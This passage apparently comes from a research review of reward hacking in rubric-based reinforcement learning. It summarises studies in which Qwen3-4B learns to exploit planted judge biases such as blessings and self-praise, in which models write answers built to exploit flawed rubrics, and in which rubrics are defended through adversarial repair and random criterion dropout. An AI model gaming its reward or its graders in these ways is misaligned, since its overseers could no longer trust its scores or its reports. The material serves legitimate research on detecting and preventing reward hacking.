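In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the bias themselves. One judge scored each answer on its rubric, a second looked for a chosen feature, and the reward was

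rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

An answer that scores 0.3 and has the feature therefore beats one that scores 0.7 without it. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, medical questions from HealthBench and general instruction following.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

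| Task and feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, so rewarding good answers discouraged it at first, and the model took longest to discover the bonus. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only six runs.

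Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely changed how fast the format spread.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the medical model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so even criteria carefully written by people don't protect a model from a biased judge. But real biases are probably less consistent than a bonus that appears every time, so these runs don't show how common such hacking is in practice.

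Because the researchers knew when reward hacking began in each case, they could also test ways of detecting it. An AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training, without seeing the planted bonus, located the start to within 20 steps on average. A monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A generated rubric can also contain a wrong criterion. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave up to 20 points for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. Under this rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest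 answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions, then had a strong model read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. These attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On the 45 hardest questions, they succeeded at least 36% of the time against generated rubrics and never against reference rubrics built from a list of claims the evidence doesn't support. The exact rates are uncertain, because the success rate for one fixed set of attacks ranged from 33% to 76% depending on how the researchers checked for dishonest answers.

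Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use such attacks to repair a rubric before training. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a generated rubric and repeats four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer with a serious defect that the rubric should fail to catch.
2. A judge checks that the answer meets every criterion, and a second judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
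3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The revision process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location.

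The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%. The number of criteria barely changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

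They then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. The length adjustment makes padding a less likely explanation for the gain, but they did not measure reward hacking during these runs.

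A scoring method's accuracy at picking the better of two existing answers is also an imperfect guide to its usefulness in training. In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, the Skywork reward model picked the better answer more accurately than the checklists did, but training with it lowered the trained model's FollowBench score.

RubricArmor uses one language model as the attacker, the repairer and the judge that confirms defects, so all three may miss the same problems. It also searches only for bad answers that get full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues' model met fewer than half of the criteria and still got worse as its score rose, so a rubric may withstand every attack and still let a model raise its score by meeting several easy criteria instead of an important one.

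### Scoring on a random subset

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria the same but change which ones count at each step. They argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. Once a model learns that a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well organised", the same trick earns points on every prompt with that criterion.

At each training step, the software randomly removes a share of the rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same subset, because GRPO compares them with each other. Removing criteria this way requires no extra judge calls.

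Suppose one response leads its group by a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses still lead by 2 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

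They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the best grade and the average grade over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
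| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the medical grade peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's grade kept rising to 72%. Dropout barely changed the peak but slowed the decline. On science, the model trained with 50% dropout still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with almost 22 without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the peak would gain much less from dropout, but finding the peak requires a second judge, and the one used here costs 20 times as much as the first.

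Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered the task. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most also did worse than leaving the weights unchanged, averaging 27.0% in medicine. It may have given more weight to the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because when one copy is dropped, another can keep rewarding the same trick. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups raises that chance to 50%. With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model's grades late in training rose by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

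Most of these results come from single training runs. The only repeated setting was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine, where two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The larger model's medical gains are no bigger than the difference of about 3 points between the two dropout runs, so the science results are stronger evidence. Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion, so a fault that the rubric never mentions goes unpenalized throughout training.

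### Human and generated criteria under the same training

Most of these experiments trained on machine-written criteria, and only one compared them with human-written criteria under the same training.

| Study | Who wrote the training criteria | Comparison with human criteria in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini and, in one run, physicians | Yes |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | No |
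| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language models (RubricHub) | No |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Physicians for the medical task; an existing dataset for the other | No |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main tests | No |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | Language models (RubricHub) | No |

In that comparison, the model trained on physicians' criteria scored 34.8% on HealthBench. Training on generated criteria led to a score of 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it hadn't. The physicians' criteria seemed to have an advantage, because HealthBench also grades answers with physicians' criteria, but they did no better than the criteria generated with reference answers. The difference of about one point between those two could easily be chance.

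This shows that criteria written by a language model can train a model to score as well as human-written criteria do, provided the language model writing them has a good answer to work from. It doesn't show which criteria are easier to exploit, because the score came from a rubric, and a rubric can miss exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one thought it had got worse.

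Mahmoud and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in favour of human criteria. They compared their trained and original models again on HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. Judges with and without the rubric agreed on the better answer in 58.5% of pairs that weren't ties, compared with 27.8% for the generated rubrics. Correctness and avoiding faults made up 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics and 8.6% in the generated ones.

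However, the prompts changed along with the rubrics, and the model had trained only on generated criteria. A model trained on the physicians' criteria might have learned to exploit those instead.
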